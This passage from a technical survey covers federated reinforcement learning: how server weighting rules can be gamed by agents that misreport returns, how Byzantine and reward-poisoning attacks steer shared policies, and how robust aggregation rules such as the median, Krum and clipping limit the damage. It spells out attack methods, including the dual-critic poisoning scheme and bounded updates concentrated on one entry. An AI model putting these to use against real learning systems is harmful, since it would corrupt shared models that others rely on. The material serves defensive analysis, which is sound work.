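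5. It rescales the returns before training in the same way and subtracts them from 1. The result is the difficulty Dᵢ, which is 1 where the shared policy did worst.
6. It computes a score and a weight for each agent:

scoreᵢ = Iᵢ·(1 + α·Dᵢ),  wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ/τ)

The coefficient α controls how strongly difficulty affects the weights, and a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Tun and colleagues set both to 1. If no agent improves, the server uses equal weights.

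Here is an example with eight agents and invented returns:

| Agents | Before | After | I | D | Score | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in empty arenas | 200 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.3% |
| 2 among random obstacles | 100 | 120 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 9.5% |
| 2 in a grid of obstacles | 40 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 31.9% |

With equal weights, each agent would have 12.5% of the total weight. If weights were proportional to the return after training, each agent in an empty arena would have 16.7% and each agent in a grid 6.6%.

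The rescaling in step 4 always sets the largest improvement to 1, however small it is. If all agents have stopped learning, the remaining differences are mostly measurement noise, but the server still turns them into very unequal weights.

### Results with simulated robots

Tun and colleagues tested FedDIA on eight simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Four robots trained in empty arenas, two among 20 pillars that moved after every episode, and two in a fixed grid of 25 pillars. The robots trained for 60 rounds, and the server averaged only their actors. Tun and colleagues then tested the shared policy in these three layouts and in two new ones, one with both random and grid pillars and one with a series of walls with gaps. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three seeds.

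| Weights | Empty | Random | Grid | Mixed | Walls | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.2 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| By return | 99.9 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| FedDIA | 98.5 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 75.5 |

Weighting by return clearly did worse than equal weights. FedDIA's lead of 6.8 points is less certain, because the standard deviations across seeds were 3.5 points for FedDIA and 4.3 for equal weights. A robot that trained alone among random pillars also reached 68.8%, so averaging with equal weights brought no gain over the best lone robot on these five layouts.

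The mean in the last column gives each layout the same weight, although half the robots trained in empty arenas. This favours a rule that shifts weight towards the harder layouts. But FedDIA also has the highest mean success when each robot is scored only on its own training layout and all robots count equally, at 87.4% compared with 83.2% for equal weights and 75.0% for weights based on return. Equal weights therefore did not maximise the mean over agents within 60 rounds, although that is the objective they correspond to.

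One likely reason is that updates close to zero dilute the others. If four of eight agents send such updates, equal averaging halves the step that the other four would take together. A larger step size on the server might fix this without any information about performance, but Tun and colleagues do not report testing one. Updates from robots in empty arenas may also make the shared policy worse at avoiding obstacles, because nothing in those robots' training preserves that ability.

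A rule that measures improvement can still perform poorly. Tun and colleagues also tested FGRL, an earlier rule that compares each agent's return with its own return in the previous round, and it reached only 56.3%. FGRL also averages the critics and mixes old local parameters with the new shared ones, so its weights may not be the only reason for the poor result.

In another test, one of the two robots in the grid was defective and took random actions during training. The mean success rate was 55.0% with equal weights, 67.0% with weights based on return and 75.6% with FedDIA. A defective robot gets low returns and improves little, so both performance-based rules reduce its weight. This does not explain why weighting by return worked better with the defective robot than without it (67.0% against 57.9%), and Tun and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

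The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weak. To test it, Tun and colleagues trained four robots, three in empty arenas and one in a grid, for 30 rounds:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Difficulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success (%) | 29.6 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 22.4 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 | not compared here |

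Tun and colleagues point out that five of the six positive values of α beat both improvement alone and difficulty alone. However, the results rise and fall without a pattern, and most of the differences are small compared with the spread across three seeds, so no value is clearly best. They did not test improvement alone with all eight robots, so the bonus may contribute nothing to FedDIA's lead.

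### When agents report their own performance

FedDIA's server does not measure any returns. It relies on the two numbers that each agent sends, and an agent can make up both. If one of eight agents reports a very low return before training and a very high one after, its improvement and difficulty both become 1, so its score is 2. The other agents' improvements are tiny by comparison, and their scores fall to about 0. With α = τ = 1, the liar's weight is

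e² / (e² + 7) ≈ 51%

and each of the others gets about 7%. This is a calculation from the formula. Tun and colleagues tested a defective agent, not a lying one.

Rejecting impossible returns would help little, because an agent can raise its weight by falsely reporting possible ones. In Tun and colleagues' task, a robot that crashes at once gets about −40, and one that reaches the goal gets about 240. In the earlier example, a robot in an empty arena that falsely reported these two values would raise its weight from 4.3% to 49%. Two agents that did this would have 71% of the weight between them.

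Other rules are open to different lies. The table shows the most weight that one liar among eight agents could get if the server accepts any number:

| Weights | False report that helps | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 12.5% |
| By data size | many samples | almost 100% |
| By return | high return | almost 100% |
| Max-min | low return | 100% |
| FedDIA | low return before, high return after | 51% |

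Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* that a server can hardly verify how much data an agent has. Hu and colleagues used a census dataset, in which people with doctorates formed one group, to test the effect of falsely reported losses. When this group added a constant to its reported loss, a max-min method performed almost as badly as a model trained on that group alone. FedMGDA+ was unaffected because it uses only gradients.

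Equal weights remove the reward for false reports, but an agent can still manipulate its update. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that triples its gradient, which has the same effect as tripling its weight.

The server can also cap the weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to agents that report low losses, but only up to a fixed maximum. A cap of one sixth would limit a liar among eight agents to 16.7% of the total weight. The same cap would roughly halve the weight of the two honest agents in the FedDIA example's grid, so it also limits what the server can gain from unequal weights.

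### What independent evaluation would change

A server could instead test every policy it receives, in a simulator or on a robot, so that an agent could not claim a return its policy does not earn. With eight agents and 200 test episodes per policy, as in Tun and colleagues' experiments, the server would have to run 1,800 episodes per round, including 200 for the shared policy. At up to 40 seconds each, these would take up to 20 hours of robot time, so in practice the server would need a fast simulator.

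However, the server usually has no copy of the agents' environments, and keeping them private may be the reason for using federated learning. The server would have to choose its own test environments, and this choice would become part of the objective. An agent that learned to handle a situation missing from the tests would get little weight, even if its improvement was real. FedDIA's difficulty signal would also disappear if all agents faced the same tests, because the shared policy's return before training would be the same for every agent. A policy could also do well in the server's tests but behave badly elsewhere.

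Sometimes the server can measure part of the outcome directly. In Haider and Mason's system, the coordinator observes the load on the shared power line and calculates each farm's contribution to an overload, so a farm cannot simply report that it caused none. To do this, however, the coordinator has to see every farm's actions, and the farms still report their own rewards.

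## Why can one manipulated update steer an average?

Even when all agents have equal weight, one agent can move the shared model arbitrarily far, because it chooses which update to send and the mean does not limit that update's effect. In value learning, the damage can also spread through honest agents' updates, because they compute their next targets from the shared values.

### Who sends bad updates

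Some bad updates are accidents. A sensor may report distances in the wrong unit, or a program may crash halfway through a round. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) mentions stalled processes and biased samples as causes. In the paper's model, the server counts a missing update as zero, so an agent that sends nothing still affects the mean.

An agent can also train correctly on false experience. An attacker can cause this by tampering with the agent's sensors or rewards, without touching its software, and the agent's owner may not notice. Finally, an agent can skip training and send whatever numbers an attacker chooses, which gives the attacker the most freedom.

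False rewards affect an agent's update only through its learning algorithm. Tabular Q-learning offers little protection, because a reward that is 100 too low makes the temporal-difference error 100 too low as well. With Adam, a false reward can change the direction of the agent's first step but has little effect on its size.

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes random system failures from adversarial attacks. Most theory covers both by letting some agents be Byzantine, meaning they may send anything, including what a carefully designed attack would send. A guarantee against Byzantine agents therefore also covers poisoned rewards, provided the attack reaches few enough agents. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) calls Byzantine failures naive and weak compared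 with carefully designed attacks, which is true of random faults but not of Byzantine agents in the usual sense.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues let Byzantine agents see every other agent's update, know the aggregation rule and work together. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, also give them full knowledge of the environment. Such attackers are useful in proofs because a defense that withstands them also withstands weaker ones. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' study knows only what a normal agent knows, namely its own observations, its own model and the policy the server sends out. None of these threat models includes a corrupt server.

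The attacker may want to lower returns for every agent, or to make the shared policy behave in a chosen way, such as always steering left. A chosen behavior that appears only in rare situations may hardly change the average return, so it is harder to notice than a general drop in returns.

### How far one update moves the mean

Suppose four honest agents send 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 for some parameter, so their mean is 2.0. If a fifth agent sends −92, the mean becomes

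(1.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 2.2 − 92) / 5 = −16.8

The shared parameter now moves in the wrong direction, more than eight times as far as the honest agents would have moved it in the right direction. Any value below −8 would have reversed the direction.

Changing one of n updates by Δ changes the mean by Δ/n, and nothing limits Δ. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine agent that knows the other updates can set the mean to any vector. An attacker that has to guess the other updates will miss its target by a little, but it can still move the mean as far as it wants. The same is true of any weighted average with fixed weights, unless the attacker's weight is zero. Adding honest agents does not help, because the attacker can send a proportionally larger update.

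Maity and Mitra simulated 2,000 agents in a grid world with 100 states, 50 actions and γ = 0.7. The agents sent estimates of their Q-learning targets, and the server averaged them. Corrupting two agents, a fraction of 0.001, was enough to make the averaged Q-table unusable. In one test, each corrupted agent added a bias of 10,000 to its messages. Together, the two agents shifted the mean of the 2,000 messages by 10 in a single round, which was as large as the largest reward in the grid world.

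### What a limit on size prevents

The obvious remedy is to limit the size of each update. If the server clips every number to the range from −3 to 3, the −92 in the example becomes −3 and the mean is 1.0. The parameter still moves in the right direction, but only half as far. With a limit of c, one agent can shift the mean by at most 2c/n, so adding honest agents now reduces the shift it can cause.

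If no reward exceeds R in size and the shared Q-table starts at zero, honest agents' targets never exceed R/(1 − γ) in size. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) shows this for an aggregation rule that keeps its output within the range of honest values. In the grid world this limit is 33.3. If the server enforced it, two corrupted agents among 2,000 could shift the mean by at most 0.067 instead of 10, but one among five could still shift it by at most 13.3. Neural network parameters have no comparable limit, so the server would have to choose one.

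A fixed limit becomes less effective as training converges, because honest updates shrink but the attacker's don't have to. Suppose four honest agents each send an update equal to the parameter's remaining distance from the optimum, and a fifth agent always sends −3. The updates cancel out when each honest one is 0.75, so training stops 0.75 short of the optimum. The server could lower the limit over time, but that would also cut large honest updates from agents that have just discovered something important, such as a rare kind of crash.

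The server can also limit the length of the whole update vector, but this does not control how the change is distributed across entries. In a Q-table with 5,000 entries, an honest update that changes every entry by 0.01 has a length of √5000 · 0.01 ≈ 0.71. A Byzantine update of the same length can put the entire 0.71 into one entry, which is 71 times as much as an honest agent changes it. With four honest agents and one Byzantine agent, the mean change to that entry is about 0.15 instead of 0.01. That may be enough to change which action ranks first in one state while the rest of the table looks normal.

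### How a false value spreads

Suppose a corridor leads to an exit, and a manipulated update makes the value of one cell 10 too high. With γ = 0.9, the next honest agent to move into that cell computes a target for the previous cell that is 9 too high. The error is 8.1 one cell further back, and still 3.5 ten cells from the manipulated one. All these agents observed the correct rewards and transitions, but their targets are bootstrapped from the shared estimates.

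This makes the error harder to remove than a bad update in ordinary averaging. Once the false value is in the shared table, honest agents report the same error in the cells leading up to it, so a server can't detect it by looking for disagreement between agents. Only agents that visit the falsified cell can correct the source, because their targets for that cell depend on what comes after it.

The Q-learning target uses the highest action value in the next state, so overestimating that value can change the target more than underestimating it. Suppose the next state has two actions worth 5.0 and 4.9, and the discount factor is 0.9. If an attacker raises the higher value by 10, the target for the previous state rises by 9. If the attacker lowers it by 10 instead, the other action's value becomes the maximum and the target falls by only 0.09.

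A single false update eventually fades if honest agents keep visiting every state and action. Let e be the largest error in the Q-table, α the server's step size and W the largest error in the aggregated targets. Maity and Mitra show that after one more round the error is at most

(1 − α(1 − γ))·e + α·W

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an old error shrinks by at least 1% per round when W = 0, so it halves within 69 rounds. If the attacker keeps attacking and W stays constant, the error can build up to W/(1 − γ), which is 10W for γ = 0.9 and 100W for γ = 0.99. The error builds up because each state on the path adds its own error to the discounted errors of the states after it.

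### From wrong values to wrong actions

A large error in Q does not necessarily change the greedy policy. In the first example of a federated round, the server's estimates for two actions were 4.0 and 4.2. Adding 1,000 to both leaves the second action ahead, but adding 0.3 to only the first makes the policy choose the first action instead.

In the grid-world test with 2,000 agents, Maity and Mitra measured the largest error in the Q-table. A bias of 10 in every entry's target raises every entry by 10/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 33, the same size as the largest possible true value. But a bias that is the same for every state and action doesn't change the greedy policy. The test therefore shows that averaging can produce useless values, but it doesn't show how much worse the agents would have behaved.

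For errors of any pattern, Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove a limit on the damage. If no entry of the Q-table is off by more than ε, the return of the greedy policy is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

below the optimum from any starting state. The argument has two steps. The greedy agent picks a worse action only if its estimated value is at least as high as that of the best action. The two estimates can be wrong by ε each, in opposite directions, so the true values differ by at most 2ε. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, and 2ε per step adds up to 2ε/(1 − γ) with discounting.

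With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so the greedy policy could lose up to a fifth of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for errors in state values, 2γε/(1 − γ), and describes it as pessimistic but finite.

The bound for Q can be reached exactly. Suppose one state has two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0.8 and leave the agent where it is. The true Q-values are 10 and 9.8, because Q assumes that the agent acts optimally after its first choice. Errors of 0.1 in opposite directions make both estimates 9.9. If the agent breaks the tie in favor of the worse action, it takes that action at every step, and its return falls by 20%, from 10 to 8, even though the true Q-values differ by only 2%.

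One agent among 50 can cause this loss while keeping its values within the possible range, here 0 to 10. The honest targets for the two actions differ by 0.2, so the 49 honest agents contribute 49 × 0.2/50 = 0.196 to the difference between the means. The Byzantine agent can contribute up to 10/50 = 0.2 in the other direction, just enough to make the worse action look better. With 52 or more agents, one attacker could no longer do this.

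Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted return can mean complete failure at a task. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal worth 1 that lies 50 steps away is worth only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 at the start. Overestimating a dead end by 0.003 and underestimating the path to the goal by the same amount can then make the dead end look better. An attacker therefore needs very little influence to mislead the policy in states far from any reward.

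Together, the two bounds imply that a lasting error of W in the aggregated targets can reduce the policy's discounted return by up to 2W/(1 − γ)². For W = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 2 when γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 but the highest possible return is 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### What honest agents experience next

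Once the shared policy has changed, honest agents collect different experience, which affects how quickly they can repair the damage. Suppose the true values of two actions are 4.3 and 4.2. Agents pick an action at random 10% of the time and otherwise take the one with the higher estimated value. Each time they take an action, the error in its estimate halves.

If an attacker raises the worse action's estimate by 1.3, the agents take that action in 95% of their visits to the state, which quickly corrects the estimate. After four tries, the remaining error is 0.08 and the better action ranks first again. If the attacker instead lowers the better action's estimate by 1.3, the correction also requires four tries, but the agents take that action in only 5% of their visits. The correction therefore takes about 80 visits instead of about four, and without random exploration it would never happen.

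Underestimates spread less through the targets than overestimates but can last longer. If the agents train a critic to evaluate the current policy, its value estimates may be accurate even when the policy is poor, so agreement among the honest agents' critics does not show that the attack has failed.

### Reward poisoning in experiments

Ma and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows only what an ordinary agent knows can harm a federated system by changing only that agent's rewards. They give the example of someone who buys a connected device, joins the system and feeds false signals to the device's sensors. The poisoned agent trains on the false rewards and sends the resulting parameters to the server, which takes the plain mean of the agents' parameters.

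With actor-critic agents, the attacker keeps two critics. It trains a private one on the true rewards, to judge which changes would do the most harm, and sends the server a public one trained on the false rewards. The shared critic therefore passes the false values on to honest agents, which use it to judge their own actions. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) found in an earlier version of the work, *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, that this worked better than using one critic for both purposes.

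A budget limits the distance between the false and true reward sequences, treated as vectors. The tests used a small budget of 1 and a large budget of 100. CartPole normally gives a reward of 1 per step. Spread evenly over 300 steps, the longest episode in the tests, the small budget would change each reward by about 0.06 and the large one by about 6.

The tests used standard control tasks, including CartPole, InvertedPendulum, LunarLander, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Agents trained with either PPO or a simple policy-gradient method without a critic. Training ran for 200 rounds, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The 2024 paper gives five local steps per round and the 2023 version gives 50, so it is unclear how long the agents trained before each round of averaging.

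| Setting | Largest group that one poisoned agent harmed |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient, small budget | 4 agents in CartPole and Hopper, 3 in InvertedPendulum and Walker2d |
| PPO, small budget | 3 agents in InvertedPendulum, 4 in the other tasks |
| Policy gradient, large budget | at least 100 agents |

With the small budget, the attacker therefore had to control a quarter to a third of the agents, and the policy-gradient attack failed with five agents. The required share stayed about the same in larger groups. In CartPole, poisoning a quarter of the agents worked in groups of 4 to 100. With the large budget, poisoning 1% of the agents was enough. This fits how a mean works, since an attacker can make up for a smaller share of agents with a larger change to their updates.

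The damage from the attacks is hard to quantify because Ma and colleagues show the returns only as curves and give no table of losses. They describe a significant gap between clean and poisoned training in every task. The 2023 version describes the policy-gradient results more cautiously, with a very clear difference in CartPole and a smaller one in InvertedPendulum. The main plots cover only the largest groups in which the attack succeeded, so they do not show how the damage declines as the group grows.

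Random changes to the rewards did much less harm. In the PPO tests, returns stayed close to those of clean training both under random changes and under an existing single-agent attack that Ma and colleagues adapted to the federated setting. The attacker could also push the shared policy towards a chosen behavior, such as always taking the same action.

Ma and colleagues also prove that poisoning one agent in one round lowers the mean return if the budget is small enough and a quantity B is positive. B is positive exactly when a very small change to the rewards already pushes the shared policy in a harmful direction, so the theorem assumes much of its conclusion. But it does show that, with the best choice of budget, doubling the number of agents cuts the guaranteed drop in return to a quarter.

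### A defense based on test returns

In Ma and colleagues' defense, the server runs every submitted policy for ten episodes and weights each agent's actor and critic by its share of the total reward. They tested this against the small budget with two agents, one poisoned, which is a hard case for any defense. The defense reduced the damage in CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed in HalfCheetah. According to the 2023 version, returns with the defense remained well below those of clean training.

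This happens partly because the agents' weights can be nearly equal. Both agents start every round from the same parameters, so their returns may still be similar after a few local steps. If the honest agent's return is 200 and the poisoned agent's is 190, the poisoned agent gets 49% of the weight. The test also measures only the actor's performance, so a false critic passes as long as the actor submitted with it performs well.

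Negative returns cause a worse problem. If two policies earn −300 and −100, dividing each by the total of −400 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the worse policy gets three times as much influence. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure in HalfCheetah to the task's difficulty, but returns there can be negative early in training, and the published algorithm has no step for handling negative returns.

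Ma and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving the server access to the agents' environments, but their own server must also run every policy in some environment. Other defenses use only the updates. They replace the mean with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median or a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest values.

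## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they cost?

When four honest agents sent 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 and a fifth sent −92, the mean was −16.8, while the honest agents' mean was 2.0. The median of all five is 2.0, and would be whatever the fifth agent sent. Robust aggregation rules apply this idea to updates with millions of entries. They limit the effect of extreme updates, but they can also discard an honest update that is unusual because its agent has learned something the others have not.

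### Five alternatives to the mean

Let n be the number of agents and f the number of Byzantine ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values the agents send for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end leaves 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.93. If the server drops f values at each end, any Byzantine value that remains lies between two honest ones.

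The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. If the distances were squared, this point would be the mean. Because they aren't, an update's influence on the result doesn't grow with its distance. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, here 2.0. For vectors it has no formula, so the server approximates it in several passes.

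Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the submitted updates. It gives each update gᵢ the score

sᵢ = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to gᵢ, and it selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, each score covers two neighbours. It is 0.04 for each of the two agents that sent 2.0, 0.08 for 1.8 and 2.2, and about 17,600 for −92, so Krum returns 2.0.

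Krum's score leaves out distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together to get one of their updates selected. Suppose five honest agents send 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, one attacker sends −130, and another sends −20, which is the mean of all seven numbers. A rule that selected the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others would choose −20. Krum counts only the distances to each update's three nearest neighbours, so it selects an honest update.

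Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, propose centered clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the result of the previous round, and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

The server leaves differences shorter than the radius τ unchanged and shortens longer ones to τ. With v = 1.5 and τ = 1, the five differences after this step are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and −1, so v moves to 1.7. Further passes bring it to 1.75. The fifth agent shifts the result by 0.25 from the honest mean, and a more extreme value would not shift it further.

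| Rule | Result for the five updates | Byzantine agents allowed | Computing cost for d parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −16.8 | none | d·n |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.0 | fewer than half | d·n |
| Trimmed mean | 1.93 | fewer than half | d·n·log n |
| Geometric median, to precision ε | 2.0 | fewer than half | d·n + d/ε² |
| Krum | 2.0 | fewer than (n − 2)/2 | d·n² |
| Centered clipping | 1.75 | up to 10% in the proof | d·n per pass |

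Centered clipping works in this example, although one Byzantine agent in five is more than its proof covers. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants in that proof.

Differences in computation between aggregation rules matter mainly for large groups. With 100 agents and a network of 1.7 million parameters, like Gorila's, the mean requires about 170 million additions. Krum computes the distance between the updates of each of the 4,950 pairs of agents, which requires about 8.4 billion squared differences.

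### How far the result can be from the honest mean

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure all such rules with one inequality. Write ḡ for the mean of the honest updates and F for the rule's output. The rule has robustness coefficient κ if

‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · 1/(n − f) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f honest agents. The right-hand side is κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean, called their spread below. The server doesn't know which agents are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of n − f agents. The definition is still in use: Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, build their analysis on it.

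In the example with five agents, the spread is 0.02. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives κ = 2.67 for the trimmed mean, so the trimmed mean is within 0.23 of the honest mean, whatever the fifth agent sends. The actual distance was 0.07.

The next table gives proven upper limits on κ for 20 agents, so a rule's actual κ may be lower. The values for Krum are for a version that counts one more neighbour and works with any Byzantine minority.

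| | 2 Byzantine agents | 8 Byzantine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.8 | 18 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.13 | 2 |

With a κ of 36, the error can be six times as large as the typical distance between an honest update and the honest mean. The trimmed mean has a clear advantage when few agents are Byzantine, because its κ approaches 0 as their share falls. For the medians and Krum, κ is at least about 1/3 if even one agent is Byzantine.

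Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example in which the honest agents disagree. Suppose 50 honest agents send −1, 50 send +1, and one Byzantine agent also sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but the Byzantine agent gives +1 a majority, so the median and Krum both return 1. The trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, is 0.01.

These values of κ don't depend on the number of parameters d, but the spread does. If the noise in every entry has variance σ², the spread is d·σ², so the error can grow with √d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares an error of about σ√(d·f/n) for the coordinate-wise rules with σ√(f/n) for the best robust estimators. These differ by a factor of √d, which is about 1,300 for a network with 1.7 million parameters. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the high-dimensional methods available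 in 2020 needed computing time proportional to d², which is impractical for a network of this size.

### Less noise makes every rule safer

If all agents face the same environment and start from the same parameters, their updates differ only through noise. If each agent then averages N independent samples before it reports, the spread falls by a factor of N. By the κ inequality, the largest possible error therefore falls as 1/√N for every rule in the table above with a finite κ, because an attacker has a narrower range of harmful values that still look ordinary.

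More agents help less. Yin and colleagues show that, for a class of well-behaved losses, the trimmed mean has an error of about

(1/√N) · (f/n + 1/√n)

and that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 agents, 10 of them Byzantine, both terms in the brackets are 0.1. With 10,000 agents and the same corruption fraction, the second term falls to 0.01 but the first is still 0.1. A hundred times as many agents therefore reduce the error by less than half, whereas without Byzantine agents they would reduce it tenfold. The coordinate-wise median has an additional error of about 1/N, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean.

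Krum loses more of the benefit of averaging because it returns a single agent's update with all its noise. Blanchard and colleagues suggest selecting several updates in turn to reduce this loss. Their guarantee for Krum requires the noise to be small compared with the true gradient. With 20 agents, 4 of them Byzantine, the typical error of an honest gradient must be below about a tenth of the true gradient's length. The true gradient approaches zero near an optimum, so agents would need ever larger batches to meet this condition.

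Agents can also reduce noise by averaging over time. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, each agent sends its momentum

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ

in place of its latest gradient. With β = 0.9 and independent noise, this cuts the variance to 1/19. A Byzantine agent that pushes slightly in the same direction every round gains nothing from this averaging, so its push stands out more clearly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some such memory is necessary. On some problems, a server that judges every round separately keeps an error proportional to the corruption fraction and the noise variance, however long it trains.

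Momentum helps only if the same agents are Byzantine throughout training. If an attacker could control different agents in each round, no method could remove the error. Averaging over many rounds has a further drawback in reinforcement learning, because the older gradients come from experience collected under earlier policies.

### Real differences leave a lasting error

Collecting more samples does not reduce the spread that comes from differences between environments. Suppose every honest agent sends its exact gradient, and the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is at most G². Training stops when the rule's output is zero. At that point the κ inequality gives

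‖ḡ‖² ≤ κ·G²

so the honest agents' mean gradient need not be zero. They could still improve their average return, but the server no longer moves. For gradient descent with T rounds, Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared length of the mean honest gradient is at most 4κG² + C/T, where C depends on the starting point and the smoothness of the loss. More training removes only the second term. No algorithm can guarantee an error below about (f/n)·G² if it has to work for all problems of this kind. The theorem covers true gradients and not the semi-gradients of Q-learning, which need their own analysis.

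The cost can be large even if no agent is Byzantine. In the earlier example with two environments, action L leads to the reward in A and action R in B. Suppose three honest agents are in A and two in B, and all send the exact gradient of their return with respect to p, the probability of choosing L. Agents in A always want to raise p and agents in B always want to lower it. Training then settles at these policies:

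| Rule | p | Return in A | Return in B | Mean over the five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56 | 8.35 | 7.98 | 8.20 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.60 | 8.45 | 7.81 | 8.19 |
| Median | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5.40 |

The median always equals the gradient of an agent in A, so p rises until every agent always chooses L. The median does not depend on how much more agents in B lose near p = 1 than agents in A gain. Krum leads to the same outcome because the three agents in A send identical updates. The trimmed mean does almost no harm here.

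### Mixing and bucketing

One remedy is to make the updates more alike before applying the robust rule. Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies the median or another rule to these averages.

In the example with 50 agents at −1 and 51 at +1, each average covers 100 updates. The agents at +1 get an average of 0.02 and those at −1 get 0, so the median falls from 1 to 0.02. In the example with actions L and R, with f set to 1, training with mixing and the median settles at p = 0.66. The mean return is 8.15, up from 5.40 with the median alone.

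Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

Mixing lowers the median's κ from 4.2 to 0.84 when 2 of 100 agents are Byzantine. When 2 of 20 are Byzantine, κ is 5.4 with mixing and 5.1 without it, so the proof does not guarantee an improvement for small groups. Mixing also requires the distances between all pairs of agents, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

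Bucketing takes less computation. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) randomly divide the updates into groups of s, average each group and apply a robust rule to the averages. This reduces the expected squared difference between honest inputs to the rule by a factor of s. But one Byzantine update is enough to corrupt a group's average. If 4 of 20 agents are Byzantine and s = 2, up to 4 of the 10 groups can be bad, which raises the Byzantine share from 20% to 40%. With s = 3, up to 4 of the 7 groups can be bad, which is a majority.

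Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing, unlike mixing, groups at random and so reduces the spread only on average. In an unlucky round it may not reduce the spread at all, and an attacker can do the most damage in such rounds. They compared both methods on handwritten digits with 17 agents whose data differed strongly. Four of the agents were Byzantine. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, in percent, averaged over five seeds. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

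| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Mixing was clearly better in this worst-case comparison, although bucketing did better under three of the five attacks when each was combined with the geometric median. Mixing also helped the trimmed mean far more than expected from the formula for κ. Even the best combination lost 19 percentage points compared with training without attackers. These accuracies are the highest each method reached during training, and a server without test data could not identify when they occurred.

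Another remedy is to share only what the agents have in common. Toso and colleagues let each agent keep its own output layer and apply a robust rule only to the layers that process the input. They prove that differences between agents then add no lasting error. The proof assumes that one shared representation suits all honest agents once each has fitted its own output layer. Wang, Yang and Su make a similar assumption for their split value function. Toso and colleagues' proof covers regression and classification, but not yet value learning.

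### When only a few agents know something

Suppose the shared table holds 0 for some state and action, and the true value is 5. One of five agents has tried the action and reports 5, while the other four have never tried it and report the table's value of 0. The mean is 1, and it rises towards 5 if this happens every round. The median is 0 in every round, so what the one agent learned never reaches the shared table.

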